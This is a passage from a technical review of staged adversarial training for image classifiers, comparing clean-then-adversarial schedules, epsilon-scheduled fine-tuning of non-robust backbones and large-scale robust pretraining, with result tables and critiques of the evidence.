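The later rows help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of adversarial epochs. Moving the switch from epoch 110 to epoch 140 removed 30 adversarial epochs and lowered the score by 1.9 points. Moving it from epoch 140 to epoch 150, around the second cut in the learning rate, removed only ten more and lowered the score by another 3.6 points.

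### A short fine-tuning stage

Standard training usually ends with a very low learning rate, so Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, raised it again for the second stage. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it against PGD for ten. During fine-tuning, the learning rate started low, rose smoothly for a few epochs and then fell quickly. They intended the slow start to protect what the network had learned from clean images, and the fast decay to leave little time for robust overfitting.

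On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network had 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy under PGD(20) at 8/255. The paper lists 87.25% and 45.84% for plain adversarial training on a slightly different network. It claims that fine-tuning cuts training time roughly tenfold, based on 486 minutes for fine-tuning and 5,418 for plain adversarial training.

That comparison seems to leave out pretraining. For CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues report about 750 minutes for standard training of the same kind of network and about 5,000 for plain adversarial training. Pretraining and the 486 minutes of fine-tuning together take about 1,236 minutes, so the speedup is about fourfold. The tenfold figure applies only when a suitable network with standard training already exists.

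On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 62% to 68.15% and robust accuracy from 20.50% to 23.29%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with plain adversarial training, but robust accuracy was two points lower. A network pretrained with extra data from a collection of about a billion images scored much higher on both measures, but the gain came from the data as well as the training order.

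Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained ResNet-18 with six schedules, each halving the learning rate at a different regular interval. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on training images but lowered it on test images. This is good evidence that the learning rate affects robust overfitting, but it gives no evidence about staging, because all six runs started from the same clean weights. Testing staging would have required running the same schedules from random weights too.

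Results from later work on geometry-aware reweighting suggest that the learning rate and the short second stage explain most of the robustness gain. In that work, a large network trained with plain adversarial training scored 51.96% under PGD(20) when evaluated with its best weights instead of its final ones. A network pretrained on clean data and then fine-tuned for ten epochs scored about the same, with about one point more clean accuracy.

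### Putting clean accuracy first

For uses such as medical diagnosis, even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, therefore looked for as much robustness as possible without any such loss. They wrote the goal as

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of L_adv(θ) + λ(L_clean(θ) − L_clean(θ_std))

L_adv is the loss under attack, L_clean is the loss on clean images, and θ_std are the weights after standard training. A large λ heavily penalizes any rise in the clean loss above its value at θ_std. The formula needs a standard network as a reference, so adversarial training also starts from that network's weights. In practice, the method relied on staying near those weights and training with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rather than on adjusting λ. The stated reason for updating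 every layer was that a perturbation affects the whole network.

They also designed a milder attack, the dynamically regulated adversary (DRA). PGD moves every pixel value by the same amount, regardless of how much it matters to the prediction. DRA moves each value in proportion to its gradient, then keeps only the changes to the most important values. For a gradient of (3, −1) and a step of 0.1, PGD moves the two values by (0.1, −0.1). DRA divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, 4, and moves them by (0.075, −0.025). If it keeps only the more important half of the changes, the result is (0.075, 0).

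On CIFAR-10, the second stage lasted 60 epochs. The limit on DRA fell from 2 to 0.5 over the first 50, and the last ten used only clean images. The attacks therefore became weaker during fine-tuning, the reverse of a curriculum. The table shows results for ResNet-50, where the TRADES network used a very small penalty to favour clean accuracy:

| Training method | Clean | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 5/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
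|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7% | 45.0% | 15.9% | 5.6% |
| TRADES | 91.4% | 53.5% | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Fine-tuning with DRA | 93.8% | 64.9% | 31.0% | 10.9% |

Fine-tuning kept all the clean accuracy and gained 20 points of robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255, but only five at 8/255. The smaller ResNet-18 lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 16 points of robust accuracy at 2/255. Hou and colleagues took this as support for their view that limited network capacity causes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

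Another comparison used DRA and PGD at settings that fooled a standard network equally often. In the staged method, replacing PGD with DRA raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and changed robust accuracy by less than two points. The choice of training method made a larger difference. With DRA, the staged method reached 91.3% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 2/255, while plain adversarial training reached 89.4% and 66.7%. Mixing clean images into training would be expected to produce this trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, whatever the starting weights.

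The test attack was also weak. It used 20 steps of ε/20, which left no spare steps to correct a wrong one, and CAT's attack had the same problem. Hou and colleagues report 5.6% robust accuracy for the standard ResNet-50 at 8/255, but 0.0% for a standard network in another comparison at the same budget. The five-point gain at 8/255 could therefore largely reflect the weak attack. The larger gain at 2/255 is more convincing, but Hou and colleagues did not check it with AutoAttack.

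### The Ignition Phase experiments

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang and colleagues return to the simplest schedule, training on clean images for the first 20 of 100 epochs (the "ignition phase") and on PGD(20) examples for the other 80. On a ResNet-50, a clean epoch took 19.25 seconds and an adversarial one 123.85, so the schedule reduced total training time by 16.9%, from 12,385 seconds for fully adversarial training to 10,293. Ten clean epochs would reduce it by 8.4% and thirty by 25.3%.

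Robust accuracy rose very quickly after the switch, mostly within five epochs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features the network had already learned. A fast rise is useful if training must end soon, but it doesn't mean the network will be more robust at the end. The full runs gave these results:

| Comparison | Clean, plain | Clean, staged | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
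| CIFAR-10, first | 70.16% | 72.97% | 36.23% | 36.21% |
| CIFAR-10, second | 69.63% | 71.33% | 36.25% | 36.70% |
| CIFAR-10, third | 71.03% | 72.41% | 35.70% | 36.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.07% | 45.85% | 16.63% | 16.23% |
| MNIST | 99.47% | 99.49% | 48.74% | 46.49% |

On CIFAR-10, staging changed AutoAttack accuracy by −0.02, 0.45 and 0.87 points, an average gain of 0.43. The unstaged baseline varied by 0.55 points across the three comparisons. The largest gain came in the comparison with the lowest baseline, and the staged network there scored slightly lower than the one in the second comparison. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the average gain could easily be chance. Staged networks were less robust on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, though the MNIST networks were trained at 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack at 64/255.

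The evidence for clean accuracy is better. It rose in every comparison, by 1.4 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, and the lowest staged result was above the highest plain one. But a further set of CIFAR-10 runs, which varied the share of clean epochs, had a lower baseline and a smaller gain:

| Clean / adversarial epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 67.5% | 40.13% |
| 10 / 90 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
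| 20 / 80 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 / 70 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 / 60 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 / 50 | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60 / 40 | 62.1% | 35.06% |

Up to 30 clean epochs made almost no difference to robustness. More than 30 reduced both robustness and clean accuracy, so the loss was not a trade-off between the two. The learning rate is a likely cause. It followed a cosine curve from its starting value to zero and had fallen to 35% of that value by epoch 60. The last 40 epochs account for only about 10% of the sum of the learning rates over all 100 epochs, so a network that starts adversarial training at epoch 60 has little opportunity to adapt to the attacks.

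Staging also improved three variants of adversarial training. The largest gain was for TRADES, whose clean accuracy rose from 72.07% to 77.85% and AutoAttack accuracy from 19.61% to 21.91%. However, TRADES reached 53.08% under AutoAttack in the comparison by Sarkar and colleagues. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the 19.61% baseline was poorly tuned, so staging may not help a well-tuned one.

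### Two stages for data with rare classes

The idea for the ignition phase came from earlier work by the same group on long-tailed data, where a few classes have many images and the others have few. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, trained on clean images for 40 epochs and on adversarial examples for 60. The second stage used a loss designed to protect weak classes:

L = α·L̄ + (β/C) Σ (L_c − L̄)² + γ Σ (L_c/Σ_j L_j)²

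L_c is the loss on class c, C is the number of classes and L̄ is the average of the class losses. If there are two classes and both have a loss of 1, the three terms before weighting are 1, 0 and 0.5. If the losses are 0.5 and 1.5, the average is still 1, but the other terms rise to 0.25 and 0.625. Minimizing these terms therefore favors similar losses across classes.

TAET was tested on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 74.67% on clean images and 30.57% under AutoAttack. AT-BSL, reported as the best earlier method, scored 72.74% and 25.26%.

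Most of the robustness gain came from the new loss. Compared with using that loss from the start, the clean stage added 7.19 points of clean accuracy but only 1.04 points under AutoAttack. Even the 1.04 points are uncertain, because two of the paper's tables list TAET with the same ordinary clean accuracy, 76.31%, but different AutoAttack accuracies, 39.24% and 37.1%. The 5.3-point lead over AT-BSL may also be partly due to robust overfitting, because AT-BSL's robustness peaked at around epoch 25 and the comparison used final weights.

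With a vision transformer trained from random weights, AT-BSL scored exactly 10% on every measure, as a network would if it gave every image the same answer. TAET reached 22.65% on clean images and 14.72% under AutoAttack. Its initial training on clean images may have prevented the same collapse, as weak early attacks did on MNIST, but the two methods also used different losses.

Wang and colleagues calculated that the clean stage reduces computation by 39.2%, but their formula mixes two units of time. They estimated that a clean epoch takes 0.139 times as much computation as an adversarial one, so the reduction should be 0.4 × (1 − 0.139), or 34.4%. The clean stage also uses less memory, but the machine must still have enough for the adversarial stage.

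The group later found that 10 to 30 clean epochs worked best on ordinary CIFAR-10, and suggested that long-tailed data needs a longer first stage. The learning rate schedule may also explain the difference. TAET kept the learning rate at its starting value until epoch 75, so a switch at epoch 40 left 35 epochs of large updates. In the Ignition Phase experiments, the rate had already fallen by about a third by epoch 40.

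### Which claims the numbers support

Starting with standard training reduces training compute, although the headline figures for fine-tuning and TAET overstate the reduction. It probably also improves clean accuracy modestly in some settings, but no gain appeared on the stronger baseline that avoids robust overfitting. The results do not support a general gain in robustness. On balanced data, the changes in robust accuracy under AutoAttack range from slightly positive to clearly negative, and the larger gains under PGD come mostly from comparisons that robust overfitting could distort.

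None of these experiments isolates the effect of stage order, because none includes a run with the same learning-rate schedule and the same number of clean epochs, but with those epochs spread through adversarial training.

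## Fine-tuning a pretrained model while the perturbation grows

Robust fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task by training it on adversarial examples made from the new task's images. Training starts from the pretrained backbone and a randomly initialized final layer, called the head. The images and classes change along with the objective, whereas two-stage training on one dataset changes only the objective. The new dataset is often small. For example, CUB, a collection of bird photographs, has 5,994 training images for 200 species, or about 30 per species.

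Nearly all widely used public backbones come from standard training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that non-robust backbones often fail when fine-tuning uses the full perturbation budget from the start, but do much better when the budget starts at zero and grows. They disputed the view, argued by several groups, that standard backbones are poor starting points and that fine-tuning should start from a robust one.

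### The case for a robust backbone

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika provided the early evidence in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). They adversarially trained a large residual network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it against PGD for five epochs on CIFAR images. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% for adversarial training from random weights. Clean accuracy was nearly the same. They reported that pretraining without adversarial examples gave no substantial robustness.

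Robust overfitting probably inflates the CIFAR-10 gain. Rice and colleagues later reached 56.8% under PGD(10) by keeping the best weights from an ordinary run, and five epochs of fine-tuning leave little time to overfit. Overfitting is a less plausible explanation for a second experiment, in which Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained only the final layer and still got robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. The rest of the network had never trained on CIFAR images, so its robustness must have carried over from ImageNet.

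Later methods tried to preserve this inherited robustness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, ran two copies of a network with shared weights. One copy normalized its internal values with averages saved from robust pretraining, and the other used averages from the current batch. They also compared three sets of starting weights for a ResNet-50, using plain adversarial training at a constant 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD(10):

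| Starting weights | Caltech-256 (objects) | CUB (birds) | Stanford Dogs (breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.99% / 31.78% | 12.38% / 3.73% | 7.27% / 3.59% |
| Non-robust backbone | 64.66% / 39.86% | 53.30% / 19.68% | 41.99% / 13.32% |
| Robust backbone | 75.90% / 48.37% | 65.74% / 26.60% | 60.09% / 19.80% |

Liu and colleagues called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness", but their results don't support so strong a claim. The robust backbone beat the non-robust one by six to nine points in robust accuracy, and the non-robust one still beat random weights by eight to sixteen points.

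*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) examined why robust fine-tuning is unstable. When a network trains on clean and adversarial losses together, the gradients of the two losses in the backbone point in nearly unrelated and sometimes opposing directions. The method therefore adds a small branch of extra weights that learns from clean images, while the backbone learns from adversarial examples and learns to match the branch's predictions. Ngnawé and colleagues report that this method, too, performed worst with a non-robust backbone.

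*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the third method, robust linear initialization (RoLI). In the first stage, RoLI trains the head on adversarial examples while the backbone stays frozen. In the second, it adversarially trains the whole network. The first stage fails with a standard backbone, leaving robust accuracy below 2% in all four cases tested. With a robust backbone, using RoLI instead of starting from a random head raised average clean accuracy over five datasets from 76.28% to 84.01% and average robust accuracy from 40.04% to 46.25%.

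Stanford Dogs accounts for two thirds of that gain in robust accuracy. On that dataset, training only the head matched full RoLI in both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, so the second stage seems to have added almost nothing. The dataset consists of ImageNet photographs, which is probably why ImageNet features needed no further training. RoLI needs two rounds of adversarial training, although *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a single-step attack does about as well as PGD in the first round.

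### A fixed budget delays learning

All these comparisons kept the budget constant during fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues did the same at first, with two non-robust vision transformers, ViT and Swin, and budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. They used the three datasets above plus Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). Even at 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14 points lower than with standard fine-tuning. At 4/255 it was at least 10 points lower, and at larger budgets it ended below 5% in some runs.

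Standard fine-tuning improved validation accuracy from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a perturbation budget of 4/255, networks began to learn around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and only after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Some runs at larger budgets never passed 5% accuracy in 50 epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues treated the first epoch above 5% as the end of the delay in learning, and found that longer delays correlated with worse final performance, with a correlation above 0.9.

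A late start could by itself cause the poor result, because the learning rate keeps falling whether or not the network has begun to learn, and by epoch 30 of 50 it is less than half its peak. Something else could also cause both the delay and the poor result, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave this open. A longer run that keeps the learning rate high until the network starts to learn would help separate the two explanations.

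In their loss curves for Swin on Cars, the clean and adversarial losses stayed nearly equal for about 20 epochs at a fixed budget of 4/255. Such a small gap is usually a good sign, but when the clean loss is also high, it suggests that the network's output hardly depends on the image. Adversarial training from random weights can fail similarly at large budgets, producing a network that gives the same answer for every image.

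### The schedule

Epsilon-Scheduling, as Ngnawé and colleagues call their method, multiplies the target budget by a factor α that depends on the epoch t:

α(t) = 0 if t < T₁

α(t) = (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) if T₁ ≤ t < T₂

α(t) = 1 if t ≥ T₂

The network first learns the task on clean images, then faces a steadily growing budget, and finishes at the full one. With T₁ = 12, T₂ = 37 and a target of 8/255, α at epoch 20 is (20 − 12)/25 = 0.32, so the budget is 2.56/255:

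| Epoch | 0 to 12 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 37 to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 | 2.56/255 | 4.16/255 | 5.76/255 | 8/255 |

Setting T₁ = 0 gives the ramp that others had used when training from random weights, and setting both to zero gives a fixed budget. Ngnawé and colleagues chose 12 and 37 based on Swin on Aircraft, one of the worst failures. Standard fine-tuning came close to its final accuracy there by epoch 11, and the average delay under a fixed budget lasted until about epoch 37. They then used the same values everywhere.

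### Six backbones and five datasets

The main experiment added four more non-robust backbones: ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt, and versions of ViT and ConvNeXt pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Every run lasted 50 epochs. Both training and testing used the version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, with seven steps in training and ten in testing. The table averages the six backbones, with clean accuracy before robust accuracy in each cell:

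| Dataset | Fixed 4/255 | Schedule to 4/255 | Fixed 8/255 | Schedule to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37% / 3.47% | 69.23% / 29.82% | 2.58% / 1.77% | 64.83% / 20.52% |
| Cars | 25.73% / 14.22% | 82.43% / 45.33% | 4.65% / 2.50% | 77.25% / 28.45% |
| CUB | 47.24% / 23.56% | 77.39% / 34.60% | 19.45% / 5.26% | 70.16% / 17.44% |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.00% / 18.82% | 70.82% / 21.50% | 19.95% / 5.66% | 59.02% / 8.59% |
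| Caltech-256 | 65.42% / 43.00% | 81.02% / 48.93% | 50.37% / 25.67% | 75.48% / 33.55% |

For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. These gains are far larger than any ramp has produced on residual networks trained from scratch at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose in all 60 comparisons.

The schedule did better on average, but not in every setting. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 settings, all on Dogs, Caltech-256 or CUB and all cases where it had not failed outright. On Dogs, the four backbones without CLIP pretraining each lost 2.6 to 5.3 points of robust accuracy under the schedule. The Dogs average rose only because the fixed budget had done so badly with the CLIP backbones. At 8/255, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 27 of the 30 settings according to the paper's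 table, though the count in its text is 28.

Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, which ought to favour the fixed budget. But the fixed baseline may still be poorly tuned, because they ranked the candidate settings by clean accuracy and limited the search to 30 minutes, when a single full run takes between 15 minutes and an hour. On a task where the network starts learning only after epoch 30, such a search provides little information about which settings work best.

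The TWINS experiments suggest that fine-tuning a non-robust backbone at a fixed perturbation budget can work much better than it did in the newer experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues. In TWINS, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a non-robust ResNet-50 at a fixed 8/255 and reached robust accuracies of 39.86% on Caltech-256, 19.68% on CUB and 13.32% on Dogs. Ngnawé and colleagues reached only 23.01%, 8.68% and 6.92% with a scheduled perturbation on a ResNet-50, although its clean accuracy was three to nine points higher. The two groups used different optimisers, pretrained weights, data splits and attacks, so the gap may have several causes.

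The possibility that the test attacks were too weak is a smaller concern. An appendix repeats the tests for Swin on Aircraft and Cars with the full AutoAttack. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points for the scheduled networks (for example, from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft at 4/255) and by at most 2.0 points for the fixed ones. Gradient masking therefore doesn't explain the large gains for Swin. The appendix doesn't cover the CLIP backbones or the datasets where the two methods are close.

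### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a different measure, which they call expected robustness. It averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

expected robustness = (1/ε_target) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to ε_target

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under an attack with budget ε. In practice, they test at every whole multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. Here are two invented networks with a target of 4/255:

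| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 68% | 55% | 42% | 30% | 55% |
| Network B | 60% | 54% | 48% | 42% | 36% | 48% |

Network B resists full-strength attacks better, but Network A's expected robustness is seven points higher because A is more accurate at small perturbation budgets. Similarly, the schedule lowered ConvNeXt's robust accuracy on Dogs at 4/255 from 31.61% to 26.31% but raised its expected robustness from 50.61% to 53.19%.

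By this measure, the schedule won all 60 comparisons, compared with 48 by robust accuracy at the target. Which measure is appropriate depends on the attacker. Expected robustness suits a setting where many inputs arrive unaltered or only slightly altered. But an attacker who can change pixels by 4/255 and wants an error has no reason to stop at 1/255, so only accuracy at 4/255 matters there. Expected robustness also counts a gain in clean accuracy as a gain in robustness, so it should be reported alongside clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the target.

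### Is it the order or the smaller budget?

The schedule's budget averages half the target over the 50 epochs, so a network might do better simply because it faces weaker attacks overall. Ngnawé and colleagues came close to controlling for this by drawing each epoch's budget at random between zero and the target. The average is again half the target, but large budgets can come at any point in training.

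| Backbone and dataset, target 4/255 | Fixed | Random | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.70% / 4.80% | 30.10% / 7.90% | 73.80% / 32.00% |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 79.97% / 57.16% | 83.45% / 55.49% | 85.43% / 56.39% |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 4.20% / 2.90% | 43.10% / 8.90% | 70.00% / 19.30% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80% / 1.60% | 8.10% / 3.90% | 90.90% / 74.10% |

The schedule beat the random budgets on clean and robust accuracy in all 18 comparisons, across three backbones, three datasets and two targets. The margin was sometimes negligible on Caltech-256 but often very large on Aircraft and Cars.

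This is better evidence for an effect of order than most work on staged robust training has produced, but it is imperfect because about a quarter of the schedule's epochs use a budget of exactly zero and another quarter use the full budget, while random draws rarely land on either. Finishing at full strength could explain some of the extra robust accuracy, but it can't easily explain the gap in clean accuracy, since strong attacks at the end should lower clean accuracy. Training with the schedule's own 50 budgets in shuffled order would isolate the effect of order.

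### How steep can the ramp be?

Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ for Swin on Cars:

| T₁ | T₂ | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.20% / 31.90% | 6.50% / 3.20% |
| 0 | 12 | 67.70% / 40.20% | 36.20% / 10.50% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30% / 40.30% | 75.40% / 19.90% |
| 5 | 5 (jump) | 64.20% / 29.50% | 4.20% / 2.40% |
| 5 | 12 | 78.40% / 48.20% | 68.00% / 24.20% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10% / 48.60% | 74.80% / 26.00% |
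| 12 | 12 (jump) | 1.90% / 1.40% | 1.30% / 1.30% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.00% / 47.30% | 78.10% / 26.60% |
| 12 | 37 (standard setting) | 84.70% / 43.20% | 78.00% / 23.50% |
| 25 | 25 (jump) | 0.80% / 0.80% | 0.80% / 0.80% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.30% / 24.80% | 81.00% / 12.10% |

After five clean epochs, increasing the perturbation to 4/255 over seven epochs instead of all at once raised clean accuracy by 14 points and robust accuracy by 19. At 8/255, training failed with the sudden increase but worked with the gradual one. The gradual increase therefore matters, not only the clean epochs before it.

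The standard schedule isn't the best for robustness. Reaching the full budget at epoch 30 instead of 37 raised robust accuracy by four points at 4/255 and three at 8/255, while clean accuracy changed by less than two points. Schedules that reached the full budget only at the end had less time to train on it and were less robust. An automatic version, which waits for validation accuracy to level off and then raises the budget until the last epoch, has the same weakness and was less robust than the standard schedule in all 12 comparisons.

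The fixed 8/255 run for Swin on Cars has 13.20% clean accuracy in the main results but 6.50% in the table above, and this discrepancy is unexplained. Differences of a few points within that table may not mean much, but the failed jumps show much larger differences.

### Why does a sudden switch fail here?

When the budget jumped from zero to full size at epoch 12 or 25, accuracy collapsed and never recovered. Yet several groups have obtained good results by training networks on clean CIFAR images for much longer and then switching straight to 8/255.

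Some late switches on CIFAR fail because the learning rate has already fallen too far. That is unlikely to be the cause when the switch comes at epoch 12, because the rate is still above 80% of its peak. The rate may instead be too high at that point. Jeddi and colleagues, whose sudden switch worked, restarted from a low learning rate and raised it over several epochs.

The optimiser could make this worse. Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each update by an estimate of the size of recent gradients. With the usual settings, this estimate averages over roughly 1,000 updates, while the estimate of the gradient averages over about ten. If a switch suddenly makes the gradients many times larger, updates can briefly grow to more than six times their normal size. With a gradual ramp, the size estimate can rise along with the gradients. This would also explain why a jump at epoch 5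 does less harm, since the clean loss and its gradients are not yet small. This explanation is still a guess, which could be tested by repeating the jump with a fresh optimiser and a low learning rate.

The datasets also differ. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of ten broad classes, while Stanford Cars has roughly 40 for each of 196 car models. These models may differ only in a grille or a lamp, details that a small perturbation can hide. Standard fine-tuning on Cars lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss, so a longer clean stage causes a larger jump in loss when adversarial training begins.

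Results with a robust backbone suggest that neither the transformer architecture nor pretraining is enough to cause the collapse. Hua and colleagues trained the head of a robust Swin on clean Caltech-256 images, then trained the whole network at a fixed perturbation size of 8/255. The network reached 83.23% clean and 52.85% robust accuracy, both higher than when training started with a random head. But Caltech-256 is an easier task than Cars, and the clean stage left the robust backbone unchanged. Ngnawé and colleagues tested sudden jumps only for Swin on Cars, so on an easier dataset even a non-robust backbone might avoid collapse after one.

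### Does the backbone have to be robust?

Ngnawé and colleagues also applied their schedule to robust backbones. This table shows ConvNeXt at a target of 4/255:

| Backbone and budget | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust, fixed | 7.60% / 4.50% | 83.27% / 61.54% | 69.60% / 43.20% |
| Non-robust, schedule | 78.40% / 38.00% | 89.41% / 61.45% | 88.90% / 57.70% |
| CLIP, schedule | 81.70% / 50.70% | 81.19% / 52.68% | 90.90% / 74.10% |
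| Robust, fixed | 78.30% / 62.00% | 85.20% / 67.11% | 86.10% / 68.40% |
| Robust, schedule | 80.20% / 49.70% | 87.92% / 66.89% | 88.40% / 63.90% |

With a robust backbone, the schedule raised clean accuracy by two or three points and lowered robust accuracy, by as much as 12 points on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues say that expected robustness still improves overall, but expected robustness for this backbone on Aircraft at 8/255 fell from 62.22% to 57.07%.

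The clean epochs at the start are a likely cause. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a robust Swin on clean Caltech-256 images, its robust accuracy at 8/255 ended at 0.16%, compared with 47.10% when they trained only the head. A schedule that begins with full fine-tuning at zero budget can thus erase much of the backbone's robustness, which the later epochs then have to rebuild. With a robust backbone, training the head first, as RoLI does, would probably work better than starting the whole network on clean images.

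The schedule closes the gap between non-robust and robust backbones in clean accuracy, but not in robustness. On Aircraft, the non-robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned with the schedule matched the clean accuracy of the robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned with a fixed perturbation budget, but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower. The non-robust model was also pretrained on more data, because its pretraining began on a larger version of ImageNet.

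The CLIP result on Cars is the best counterexample to the claim that robust pretraining is necessary. The CLIP backbone was not trained on adversarial examples before fine-tuning, yet it ended almost six points more robust than the robust ConvNeXt with a fixed budget. However, its pretraining data included about two billion captioned images, and it fell well behind on Aircraft and Caltech-256. Its 74.10% on Cars still needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

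The schedule also changes the conclusion about large-scale pretraining. Using a fixed budget, Hua and colleagues had found that a CLIP backbone was no more robust after fine-tuning than one pretrained on ImageNet, and concluded that more data could not replace robust pretraining. In the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues at 4/255, the CLIP version of ViT averaged 5.74% robust accuracy with a fixed budget, against 16.89% for the ordinary version. With the schedule, the CLIP version averaged 39.14% and the ordinary version 22.66%. The earlier ranking therefore reflected how poorly CLIP backbones fine-tune when the perturbation starts at full size, as well as how much robustness their features can support.

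Changing the loss may be another way to make CLIP backbones easier to fine-tune. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps CLIP's original image-and-caption objective during adversarial fine-tuning and reports significantly better robustness across new datasets. If much of the difficulty comes from an abrupt change of objective, combining this approach with a growing perturbation budget might work well.

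Robust pretraining has gained some theoretical support. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that adapts to a new task from clean examples in its input, with no weight updates. After adversarial pretraining, it can approach the best possible robust predictor for each task. This shows that a robust start can be sufficient in a very simple setting, with data drawn from Gaussian clusters, but not that it is necessary. The result also points to an economic argument for robust pretraining, since a large developer could pay for it once and license the model, whereas every user of a non-robust backbone has to pay for adversarial fine-tuning on each new task.

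## Training an already robust model against stronger attacks, new attacks or finer labels

A robust backbone is a valuable starting point, but training one takes a great deal of computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which reported the first ImageNet classifier trained against PGD, used 53 parallel workers. Developers can reduce the computation by training against a weak attack first, then continuing from those weights with a stronger one. They can also teach a model that resists one kind of attack to resist others, or one that robustly separates broad classes to separate finer ones. In each case, the model begins the later stage with some robustness, which further training can build on or destroy.

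### Small images and weak attacks first

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained robust vision transformers with up to a billion parameters, when the largest earlier robust models had about 200 million. Their recipe, AdvXL, has a long, cheap stage followed by a short, expensive one. On ImageNet alone, the settings were:

| | First stage | Second stage |
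|---|---|---|
| Image size | 112 × 112 | 224 × 224 |
| Attack | PGD(1) | PGD(3) |
| Images processed, counting repeats | 256 million | 38.4 million |

A transformer's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches, and a 112 × 112 image has a quarter as many patches as a 224 × 224 image. PGD(k) takes k + 1 passes, so each image requires the equivalent of half a full-sized pass in the first stage and four in the second.

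On ImageNet alone, that comes to 128 million full-sized passes for the first stage and 154 million for the second, so the short second stage takes more than half the computation. The savings are much greater in a long training run. For the largest models, the first stage processed 5.12 billion images, shrunk to 84 × 84 and attacked with PGD(2). This took the equivalent of about 2.2 billion full-sized passes, and all later training added a tenth of that.

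Wang and colleagues estimate that training on all those images at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation. That factor is consistent with training at 336 × 336, which they used only for a brief final stage. At 224 × 224, the factor is about nine.

### What the second stage adds

To test their design, Wang and colleagues trained a mid-sized transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet with different settings for each stage. The model and the data are the same in every row below, and PGD(20) has a budget of 4/255:

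| First stage | Second stage, at 224 × 224 | Clean | PGD(20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD(1) at 224 × 224 | PGD(3) | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| PGD(1) at 112 × 112 | PGD(3) | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| PGD(3) at 112 × 112 | PGD(3) | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| PGD(1) at 112 × 112 | PGD(1) | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| PGD(1) at 112 × 112 | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Using the weak attack in the first stage halved that stage's computation. Robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%, and clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher. This is good evidence that strong attacks are unnecessary for most of training, but no evidence that weak early attacks make the final model more robust.

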